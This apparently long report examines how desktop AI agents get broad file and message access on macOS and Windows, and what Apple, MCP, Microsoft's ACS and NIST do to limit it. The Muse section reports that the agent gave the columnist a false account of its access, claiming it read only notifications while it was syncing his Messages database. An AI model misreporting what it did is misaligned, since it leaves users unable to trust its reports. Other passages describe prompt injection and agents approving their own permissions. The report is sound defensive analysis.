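A command-line program has no window in which to ask for consent, so TCC applies the settings of the app that launched it. That app is usually Terminal. If Terminal has Full Disk Access, so does every tool that runs in it.

Suppose a developer gives Terminal Full Disk Access so that a backup script will work. Months later, they start a coding agent in the same app. The agent's commands can read the developer's message history, although nobody asked whether the agent should have that access. North Pole Security's *Protect iMessage Database from Unauthorized Access* warns that programs can read the history in this situation. A Seatbelt profile could still block the agent from reading the history, but the developer or the agent's maker would have to write that rule.

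Code editors have the same problem. According to its documentation, people who run macos-messages, a tool that reads the Messages database, inside Visual Studio Code should give Full Disk Access to the whole editor. The tool can then also read their contacts without further permission. Access meant for one small program therefore covers everything the editor launches, which may include an agent. Helper apps also normally come under their parent app's settings, so a local MCP server would probably share any Full Disk Access the user gives to the desktop app that starts it.

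One exception is the Claude agent built into Xcode, Apple's programming app. *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, a post on Apple's developer forum, reports that the agent needed its own permission for the Desktop folder. The user refused by accident and then couldn't find the agent in System Settings to reverse the decision. Giving an agent separate permissions from the app around it is a good idea, but users need a way to manage them.

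Users have fewer options for background services. They can add a service to the Full Disk Access list individually, but according to The Eclectic Light Company, they can't normally give it access to individual folders. Someone whose assistant runs permanently in the background and needs only the Documents folder may therefore have to choose between granting it Full Disk Access and granting it no access.

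### No narrower way to read Messages

In August 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature to ChatGPT's Mac app that could read, summarize, write and send text messages. ETV Bharat's *Apple Plans Stricter Mac Privacy Controls Amid Growing AI Agent Risks* (2026) reports that users had to turn on Full Disk Access to give ChatGPT information from Apple's Messages app. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for tasks such as cancelling subscriptions. Muse also needs Full Disk Access to read messages, and users must turn on its Messages connector as well.

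The Messages app keeps a person's history in a single database. An assistant looking up the address for tonight's dinner needs only a few recent messages from one conversation, but Full Disk Access lets it read every conversation, along with the user's mail and browsing history.

macOS handles contacts differently. An app requests them, macOS displays a standard dialog with the app's stated reason, and the user answers. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, points out that an app can't request Full Disk Access in this way, check whether it has it, or ask for only part of it. His spam filter needs the user's mail, but the only permission that provides it also covers messages and browser history.

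In *Muse privacy and trust*, another developer, Reece (2026), describes adding code to his own Mac app to test whether it could read the Messages database without Full Disk Access. Like Muse, his app doesn't run in a sandbox. macOS refused to let it read the database.

OpenAI and Meta therefore seem to have had no narrower macOS permission to request for reading a user's message history. This case supports the missing-standard explanation better than any other so far. But fixing the problem didn't require an industry standard, because Apple controls both Messages and macOS and had already built a narrower request for contacts.

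The two companies could have given the permission to a small background service that read only the conversations the user selected and passed those to the agent. Installation would have been harder, and the service itself would still have had access to everything. But an agent misled by planted text couldn't have used that access to open the user's mail.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse has finer controls of its own, which let users allow reading without writing and limit a permission to one task, service or period of time. A component called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. These limits depend on Meta's software working correctly, because macOS only distinguishes between apps with Full Disk Access and apps without it.

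### The dispute over Muse

Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc. magazine, installed Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he uses to test agents. On 19 September, Muse suggested that he write an article about his decision not to buy the new iPhone, which he had been discussing privately with a podcast co-host. It also mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline, according to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*.

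Aten asked Muse how it knew. Muse replied that its Mac app had read notifications on the screen and that it had no access to his chat history. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that Aten then found Muse was syncing his Messages database and had reached row 187,462. Aten says he never gave Muse Full Disk Access and that Muse wasn't in the list of apps that had it.

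Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without permission. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said that Muse can't read messages unless the user turns on both Full Disk Access and the connector, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*. Aten had asked the agent about its access, as most people would, and David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs conceded that its answer was wrong and that notifications were not the source.

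Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, tried to reproduce the events by recording Muse's first run on a virtual Mac. Muse could open the Full Disk Access page in System Settings, but only the user could turn the permission on. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reports Johnson's conclusion that if Muse uploaded the database, Aten must have granted access at some point. Reece also considered whether Muse could have used another app's access by controlling Terminal. When he tried this, macOS showed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed.

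These tests make a forgotten or misunderstood grant the most likely explanation. They can't rule out an unknown flaw in macOS, because neither developer examined Aten's computer. Aten also says he declined to connect Messages but later found the connector turned on in Muse's settings. That setting is part of Meta's software, so tests of macOS can't show who or what changed it.

Heer finds Aten's account confusing, but reads a follow-up article as suggesting that Muse could still read Aten's messages after he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again. Heer thinks this might mean macOS has a security problem. A simpler possibility is that Muse was using messages it had already copied to the virtual machine in Meta's cloud where it keeps users' data. Stone was right that a user can revoke access at any time, but on a Mac this only prevents further reading and doesn't retrieve what the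 agent has already sent elsewhere.

### Apple's notice and the November changes

On 2 October Apple said it would require "very explicit user action" to grant Full Disk Access. It said the permission was meant for backup apps, but that some developers were using it in ways that exposed users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without the users fully understanding this. It expected the risk to grow as agents became more capable and autonomous. Apple also noted that an app with access to messages affects the privacy of the other people in the conversation, who have no say.

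The first test version of macOS 27.3 followed on 3 November. *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* (International Business Times UK) reports that a researcher called pdfu found two unfinished features in the version's code. One would stop apps from appearing automatically in the Full Disk Access list after macOS denies them access to a file. The other, "Private Folders", would let users grant access one folder at a time.

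Apple announced its changes with the second beta on 16 November. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes what a user had to do to grant an app full access:

1. Click a plus button in System Settings and find the app on the disk.
2. Pass over the default button, "Choose Folders", and click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
3. Click a red OK button for each type of data that the app could reach.
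4. Turn on Full Disk Access, enter a password and confirm the change.

The password helps stop an agent that controls the mouse from approving its own access, but the default button matters more because a user who wants help with invoices can now give an agent access to only the folder that contains them.

Apple also split a second broad permission, "Device Control and Data Access", which let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. The permission was quite new. In August, dmccluskey (2026) reported its prompts on a forum for Mac administrators, in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control*. macOS 27.3 divides it into Accessibility, for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, for apps that automate others. The second lets the user choose which apps an agent may control. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New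 Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes the example of allowing access to Mail but not Messages.

Users can also require an app to ask each time it needs access, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*. An indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another through the new override. *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) describes a similar menu listing the apps that have Full Disk Access. Such a list could help someone who has forgotten that they gave an app access, but it doesn't show what the app has read. It probably wouldn't have settled the Muse dispute if Aten had already turned the permission off.

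Developers of backup and assistive apps can apply for entitlements that keep the earlier, simpler process for new installations, though known apps of these kinds keep it for now without applying. Permissions granted before the update remain in force, including any agent's Full Disk Access. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* notes that people have to review those permissions themselves. Apple avoided breaking apps that people rely on, but the update gives the least protection to the users it was most worried about, those who had already granted access without understanding it.

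macOS 27.3 was still in beta on 1 December, when MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reported the third public beta. TuttoTech's *Sono disponibili le Beta 3 "per lo sviluppo" di iOS 27.3* (2026) estimated from the previous year's schedule that the final release would come by mid-December.

The details were still changing. The German article *macOS 27.3* reported that users of the second beta could turn off the new warnings with Terminal commands, but lost some of the finer controls if they did. The third beta removed some of these options, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*. Removing them seems wise on a computer where agents also run commands. The same beta made granting access a little easier, because the plus button now lists apps that have recently asked for it.

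### What an app still can't request

Apple kept the idea behind Private Folders, since users can now choose folders, but it may have changed the feature along with the name. When pdfu's findings came out, the news site 9to5Mac cautioned that the feature might not be able to grant access to the folder with the Messages database. If it can't, OpenAI and Meta still have to ask for access to everything to read one conversation.

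An app also can't tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has granted, a limitation Tsai calls crucial. The developer has to write instructions for the user to follow in System Settings. If users aren't sure what to choose, Apple advises them to contact the app's developer. This is awkward for an agent because the developer can't predict the agent's tasks.

On macOS 27.3 the user can grant an agent access to a single folder, but the agent has no standard way to ask for it beyond the existing prompts for places such as Documents. Windows has roughly the opposite weakness, since an agent in Microsoft's workspace can ask for access, but only to six folders together. A permission bridge would need both a standard way for agents to ask and a way for users to grant a single folder.

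Tsai also wants read-only access, so that an app could search his data without being able to damage it. This may be harder to add than it sounds, because TCC checked only reading in The Eclectic Light Company's tests. If it still does, a read-only grant would require a new check on writing.

### Warnings, utilities and Siri

Before anyone had seen the new settings, Tsai objected that a scarier warning would not make users safer if the choice remained all or nothing. Someone who installs Muse probably wants it to read some of their messages or mail, so they have to accept the warning and share everything. A warning may also shift the blame from Apple to the user. The November changes address much of this objection for ordinary folders, but it still applies wherever Full Disk Access is the only option.

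Makers of utilities had other worries, because many kinds of apps depend on Full Disk Access, which Apple presented as a permission for backup apps and later also for security software. All but one of Tsai's apps use it, often to work around a missing or faulty macOS interface. Heer gives it to disk utilities, Terminal and the design app Sketch. The writer John Gruber feared he might have to approve such apps every time they did something, and Ben Lovejoy of 9to5Mac urged Apple not to ask people for confirmation every week, as it had done for screen recording.

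Apple avoided the worst of this by making repeated requests optional. Gruber said the changes gave users more control over their Macs, and Viticci thinks they could even lead more people to try agents from companies they don't fully trust. Some testers still complained that they couldn't dismiss the menu bar indicator for window managers they had already approved. Tsai also reports that TCC is unreliable. Apps that customers add sometimes don't appear in the list, and in the worst cases customers have to reinstall macOS. A more complicated permission system will be hard to trust until Apple fixes these problems.

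Competition is the harder objection. According to Viticci, Siri has abilities similar to those Full Disk Access provides, but it doesn't go through the same approval process or appear in the list. Heer notes that users have to exclude an app to deny Siri access to it, whereas a rival agent starts with no access. The update widens this gap. It adds warnings for other companies' agents, but lets Siri manage files and folders, as the German site appgefahren reports, and carry out more complex actions in Messages.

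Apple's stated reasons are about privacy, and they are good. The message history is sensitive and belongs partly to other people, and the Muse dispute showed how easily a user can lose track of what an agent can read. Heer replies that Apple's own record is mixed, since iCloud backups by default include messages in a form that Apple can decrypt, but he doesn't believe the company's motive is to protect Siri. Users also have more reason to trust Apple with this data than to trust a new agent with it, because Apple already makes the operating system that protects it.

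But the fairness of the arrangement doesn't depend only on Apple's motive. If Siri can carry out individual actions in Messages, Apple can evidently define narrower operations than reading the whole database. It could let users grant some of them to other agents through the same kind of dialog it uses for contacts. That would do more for privacy than another warning, and it would remove rival developers' best argument for requesting Full Disk Access.

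## 2025 to 2026: attempts at a common permission standard

The new Windows and macOS controls use different settings and prompts, so a developer who supports both systems has to learn each separately. Other efforts in 2025 and 2026 aimed at permission rules that would work across products. These efforts directly test the claim that agents are given the user's full rights because no common standard exists. The claim fails wherever developers ignored a suitable standard.

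### Three layers

A user might ask a local agent to add up last quarter's invoices and email the total to their accountant. The email service has to identify whether the request comes from the user or an agent acting for them. Some program has to check whether the agent may use its email tool to send this message to this address. The operating system has to control which folders the agent's process can open as it looks for invoices.

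These decisions belong to three layers: identity, tool calls and operating-system access. Limits in one layer don't make up for missing limits in another. With identity alone, the email service can record that an agent sent a message, but the agent can still send it to the wrong person. A rule that allows email only to the accountant doesn't stop the agent from reading the user's tax returns, or from sending them with a shell command instead of the email tool. If the operating system gives the agent access only to the invoice folder, the agent can't open the tax returns, but it could still email the invoices to a stranger.

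### Remote MCP servers

MCP already gives tools from many developers a common format, so it is an obvious place to define common permissions. According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), the 28 July 2026 revision was the first since the project came under the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how an agent's app gets access to a server over the web. Authorization is optional, but web servers that offer it should follow these rules, which build on OAuth. Suppose a remote server stores the user's documents:

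1. The app contacts the server without an access token. The server refuses and names the scope, or permission, that the request needs, such as "files:read".
2. The app finds the authorization server responsible for that MCP server and opens its page in the browser, where the user approves the request.
3. The app receives a token for that MCP server and sends it with every request.
4. If the agent later tries to save a change, the server refuses again and names "files:write". The app can then ask for a new token that covers both.

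This provides most of a permission bridge, because the agent can ask for a further right when it finds it needs one, and a server outside the agent enforces the answer. Tokens can also expire. A server must reject tokens issued for any other service and must not pass on the ones it receives, which prevents one form of the confused deputy problem. The July revision also bars an app from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another (Model Context Protocol change list, 2026).

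However, the grants are only as narrow as the scopes a server's developer defines. "files:read" might cover one folder or everything the user has stored. If the server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the app asks for every scope the server lists as supported. MCP's maintainers intend that list to hold only the minimum needed for basic use, but a careless developer could include every scope.

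Rights also tend to accumulate. When the app asks for a new scope, it should include the ones it requested before, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. This spares the user repeated approvals, but an agent that needed write access for one minute keeps it for as long as the token and its renewals last. Elastic least privilege instead penalizes the agent for every right it hasn't returned.

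For remote servers, developers have a standard way to request narrow permissions. If a remote connector requests access to everything in an account, the cause is more likely the scopes its developer chose than a gap in the protocol.

### Local MCP servers

MCP's maintainers tell developers of local servers not to follow the protocol's authorization rules. A server that communicates over standard input and output should instead take its credentials from the environment, which in practice often means access keys that the app passes in environment variables. The rules therefore exclude MCP's original use, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a single app communicating with a local server process.

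The exemption makes sense for token-based authorization, because a token could control which requests a local server accepts from the app but not which of the user's files the server opens. Only the operating system can limit file access, and MCP doesn't define a way to tell the operating system what a server needs.

The Model Context Protocol also long lacked rules for installation. According to a proposal to the protocol on security requirements for client apps, the specification at the time did not cover one-click setup of local servers. An app could run the setup commands without showing them to the user, and people could get used to running anything labeled "MCP server". Showing the command would help a knowledgeable user spot an obvious fraud, but the program would still start with all the user's rights.

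### Roots

MCP did have a feature, called roots, that looked like a limit on folders. A root is the address of a folder or file that the app lists as relevant to the work. A server requests the list of roots to find out where to operate, and the app replies with, for example, the project folder.

The Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes the list of roots as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". Its guide to client features explains that the protocol asks servers to stay within the list but does not require it, because servers run code that the app can't control. The guide recommends roots for preventing accidents with trusted servers, and says that real security has to come from file permissions or a sandbox.

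In the guide's example, a travel-planning server receives three roots: a workspace, a folder of templates, and a folder with clients' passports and travel documents. A correctly written server uses only those folders, but the roots don't restrict what its process can access, so a malicious server could read the user's tax records as easily as the templates.

The maintainers' reason is sound for a server on someone else's machine but weaker for a local one, because the app starts that server itself. The app could have used the operating system's own tools to start it in a sandbox that opened only the folders listed in the shared message. AgentBound did much the same with folders that the user chose. Anthropic, for one, did not use this narrower approach for local servers in Claude Code.

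Even with enforcement, roots would have been only a partial permission system, because a server can request the list of folders but cannot ask the app to add one. MCP has a separate feature, elicitation, that lets a server ask the user a question in the middle of a task, such as whether to confirm a $3,000 holiday booking. A server could use it to ask whether it may read the Pictures folder, but the user's answer would not grant access if the system had blocked the folder, or remove access the server already had.

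The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol deprecated roots in the July revision. The proposal behind the decision gives three reasons: few apps and servers used the feature, servers did not have to respect it, and developers had clearer ways to pass the same information. Roots will stay in the specification for at least twelve months, so they cannot be removed before late July 2027. According to the protocol's *Provide roots*, nothing replaces the request, and developers should give the server its paths directly, for example as an input to each tool call.

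Some software will lose a safeguard as a result. *SEP-2577 Deprecations*, a notice from the MCP software toolkit mcpkit, lists functions for setting allowed roots and checking paths against them, all scheduled for removal in version 0.4. These functions could help only with cooperative servers, by catching mistaken attempts to reach paths outside the allowed roots.

The low adoption counts against the simplest version of the missing-standard explanation, because developers had a shared way to state which folders mattered and most didn't use it. Developers adopted MXC much faster. The comparison is imperfect, since MXC came from the company that makes the operating system and saved developers a lot of work, but it does suggest that few developers will use a common vocabulary unless something enforces it.

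### The Agent Control Specification

One advantage of passing paths in tool calls is that a program checking each call can see them. Microsoft published a common format for such checks, the Agent Control Specification (ACS), on 2 June 2026, the same day as the MXC preview. *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (Microsoft, 2026) compares ACS to MCP and presents it as an open standard for safety controls.

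A developer or security team writes a manifest, a file that lists the rules and the points at which to apply them. The technical article by Microsoft defines eight points, including when the user's request arrives, before and after each call to the model, and before and after each tool call. (The launch post counts five.) At each point:

1. The program that runs the agent pauses and passes ACS a snapshot of the situation, such as the tool's name, its inputs, the earlier calls and the sensitivity of the data so far.
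2. ACS can gather further evidence, for instance from a classifier that looks for confidential text.
3. A policy engine applies the rules and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate.
4. The program carries out the verdict. ACS also specifies what happens if the check itself fails, and the default is to block.

Microsoft's example is an email agent that must not write to people outside the company. The rule runs before each use of the email tool and denies the call if the recipient's address is external. The same manifest produces the same decision in Python and Node.js programs. In the invoice task, a similar rule could allow email only to the accountant.

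ACS can also take account of what the agent has already done. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely use a token for the messaging service Slack to post a meeting summary, but posting becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control checks only whether the token allows posting, so it treats both cases the same. ACS thus addresses the problem of permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination, which several of the research systems had difficulty with.

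Microsoft contrasts ACS with instructions in a prompt, which the model may not follow, and ACS is clearly better in that respect. But the agent's own software, rather than the operating system, enforces the rules. ACS evaluates only what the snapshot contains, so a rule can't account for an earlier file read that the program left out. Like other checks on commands, ACS can't monitor what a script does once it starts, so it still needs a sandbox underneath. Microsoft supplies sandboxing and identity in other parts of the same toolkit.

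The code is open source under the MIT licence, and the manifest in the published example has the version number 0.3.1-beta. At launch, Microsoft named KPMG and Zscaler as customers and listed nine partners, including IBM and CrewAI, which makes software for building agents. It said they had endorsed the specification and were building integrations. Microsoft did not name Anthropic, OpenAI or OpenClaw's developers, who make the best-known local agents.

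There is little evidence that ACS works. In a later article, Microsoft described using it on invented test cases to correct the behaviour of a demonstration agent for bank customers. The company cautions that the results illustrate a method and are not an industry benchmark.

### NIST's project on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began with agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) that would cover how to tell agents from people, grant and delegate rights to agents, log their actions, and track where their data came from.

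NIST is not proposing a new standard. The planned result is a practice guide, with example systems built from commercial products and existing standards. Besides MCP and OAuth, the candidates include:

- OpenID Connect, which lets one service confirm a user's identity to another
- SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs
- SCIM, which creates, updates and removes accounts across systems
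- Next Generation Access Control, which bases access on attributes of users and data and can change its rules in response to events

The last comes closest to what an agent needs, because an event such as the start of a new task could trigger a change in the agent's rights. But Booth and colleagues leave the hardest question to the public, which is how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. They also ask how to handle data that becomes more sensitive when an agent combines it, and whether a user authorized to see each piece is also authorized to see the result.

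The public comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a 10 November conference talk by one of the paper's four authors. The listing still calls the project "planned", and there is no guide to adopt yet. NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis.

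One response, from a small company called Project Navi, came close to describing a permission bridge. It proposed splitting a software-development agent into three containers: an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a runner that holds the privileges. The agent would get its capabilities on a lease, and a person would give informed consent where the system required it. This is one company's design, not NIST's position, but it shows that developers can describe the missing bridge in some detail.

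The initial project also leaves out personal computers. Booth and colleagues chose company uses because an organization has more control over its agents and the systems they reach, and they mention individuals' agents only as a possible later subject. This is a sensible starting point, but even a successful project may at first do little for someone who installs an agent at home.

### Who has to limit the agent

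A standard also has to fit how responsibility is divided, because no single party controls all three layers. An agent's developer can tie permissions to the current task instead of granting them to the agent permanently, and can check each tool call before it runs. Whoever deploys the agent knows where it will work, so they can narrow its permissions further, decide which actions need fresh approval, and avoid giving it excessive rights on the computer. A cloud platform can supply isolated environments with restricted files and network access. Whoever controls the finished product is responsible for enforcing that isolation. That is the developer for a packaged app, and the company and its cloud platform for a system the company assembles itself.

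This division suits organizations with security staff. On a home computer, the user is the deployer, and few users can write a sandbox policy. A local agent usually has no cloud platform around it, so the platform's role falls to the maker of the operating system. If the agent's developer also leaves the limits to the user, as OpenClaw's developers do by default, only the operating system could still impose them.

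### Shared standard or platform controls

The first argument for a shared standard is that it would reduce duplicated work, such as writing the same file policy once for Claude Code and again for Codex. Microsoft similarly complains that companies have to rewrite each rule for every framework they use to build agents, and that their security teams have no single place to audit the rules. The burden is heaviest for small projects such as Nanobot, whose sandbox worked only on Linux.

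A shared standard would also clearly help with rights that only an online service can define, such as the right to comment on a single GitLab issue. Without common rules, every agent maker would need a separate arrangement with every service. MCP's authorization rules avoid much of that work.

The argument that each platform's own controls are enough is stronger for files and programs on a computer. Android and iOS have no common permission system, but both give apps much narrower access than desktops do, and developers write to each platform's rules. Apple and Microsoft can also enforce the rules they define, whereas MCP's maintainers could only recommend that servers respect roots, and referred developers to the operating system for actual security.

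The phone comparison is imperfect, however, because desktop agents still start with most of the user's rights. Phone developers ask for narrow rights because the platform gives their apps nothing more by default. Requiring agents to ask probably matters more than standardizing how they ask. A common format that isn't enforced could fail as roots did.

Platform controls would therefore be enough for local files if each platform made them compulsory for agents and let an agent request access to a specific folder. Neither Windows nor macOS did both in 2026. The table shows what each effort covers.

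| Effort | Who the agent is | Which tool calls it may make | What it can reach on the computer | Can it ask for more during a task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP authorization (remote servers) | Identifies the app | Enforced by the server | Empty | Yes |
| MCP roots (local servers) | Empty | Empty | Advisory and deprecated | No |
| ACS | Empty | Enforced by the agent's software | Empty | A rule can escalate an action |
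| NIST project | Planned | Planned | Empty | Open question |
| AgentBound (research) | Empty | Empty | Enforced by a container | No |
| Windows agent accounts and MXC | Separate account; Entra identities promised | User chooses connectors | Enforced by Windows | Only for six folders together |
| macOS 27.3 | Identifies the app | Empty | Enforced by macOS | Only through existing prompts |

Nine cells are empty: three in the identity column (roots, ACS and AgentBound), three under tool calls (roots, AgentBound and macOS) and three under access to the computer (MCP authorization, ACS and NIST). The last three matter most for local agents because those efforts are the strongest candidates for industry-wide standards. A standard permission bridge therefore exists for remote MCP servers, but not for a local agent that discovers partway through a task that it needs access to another folder.
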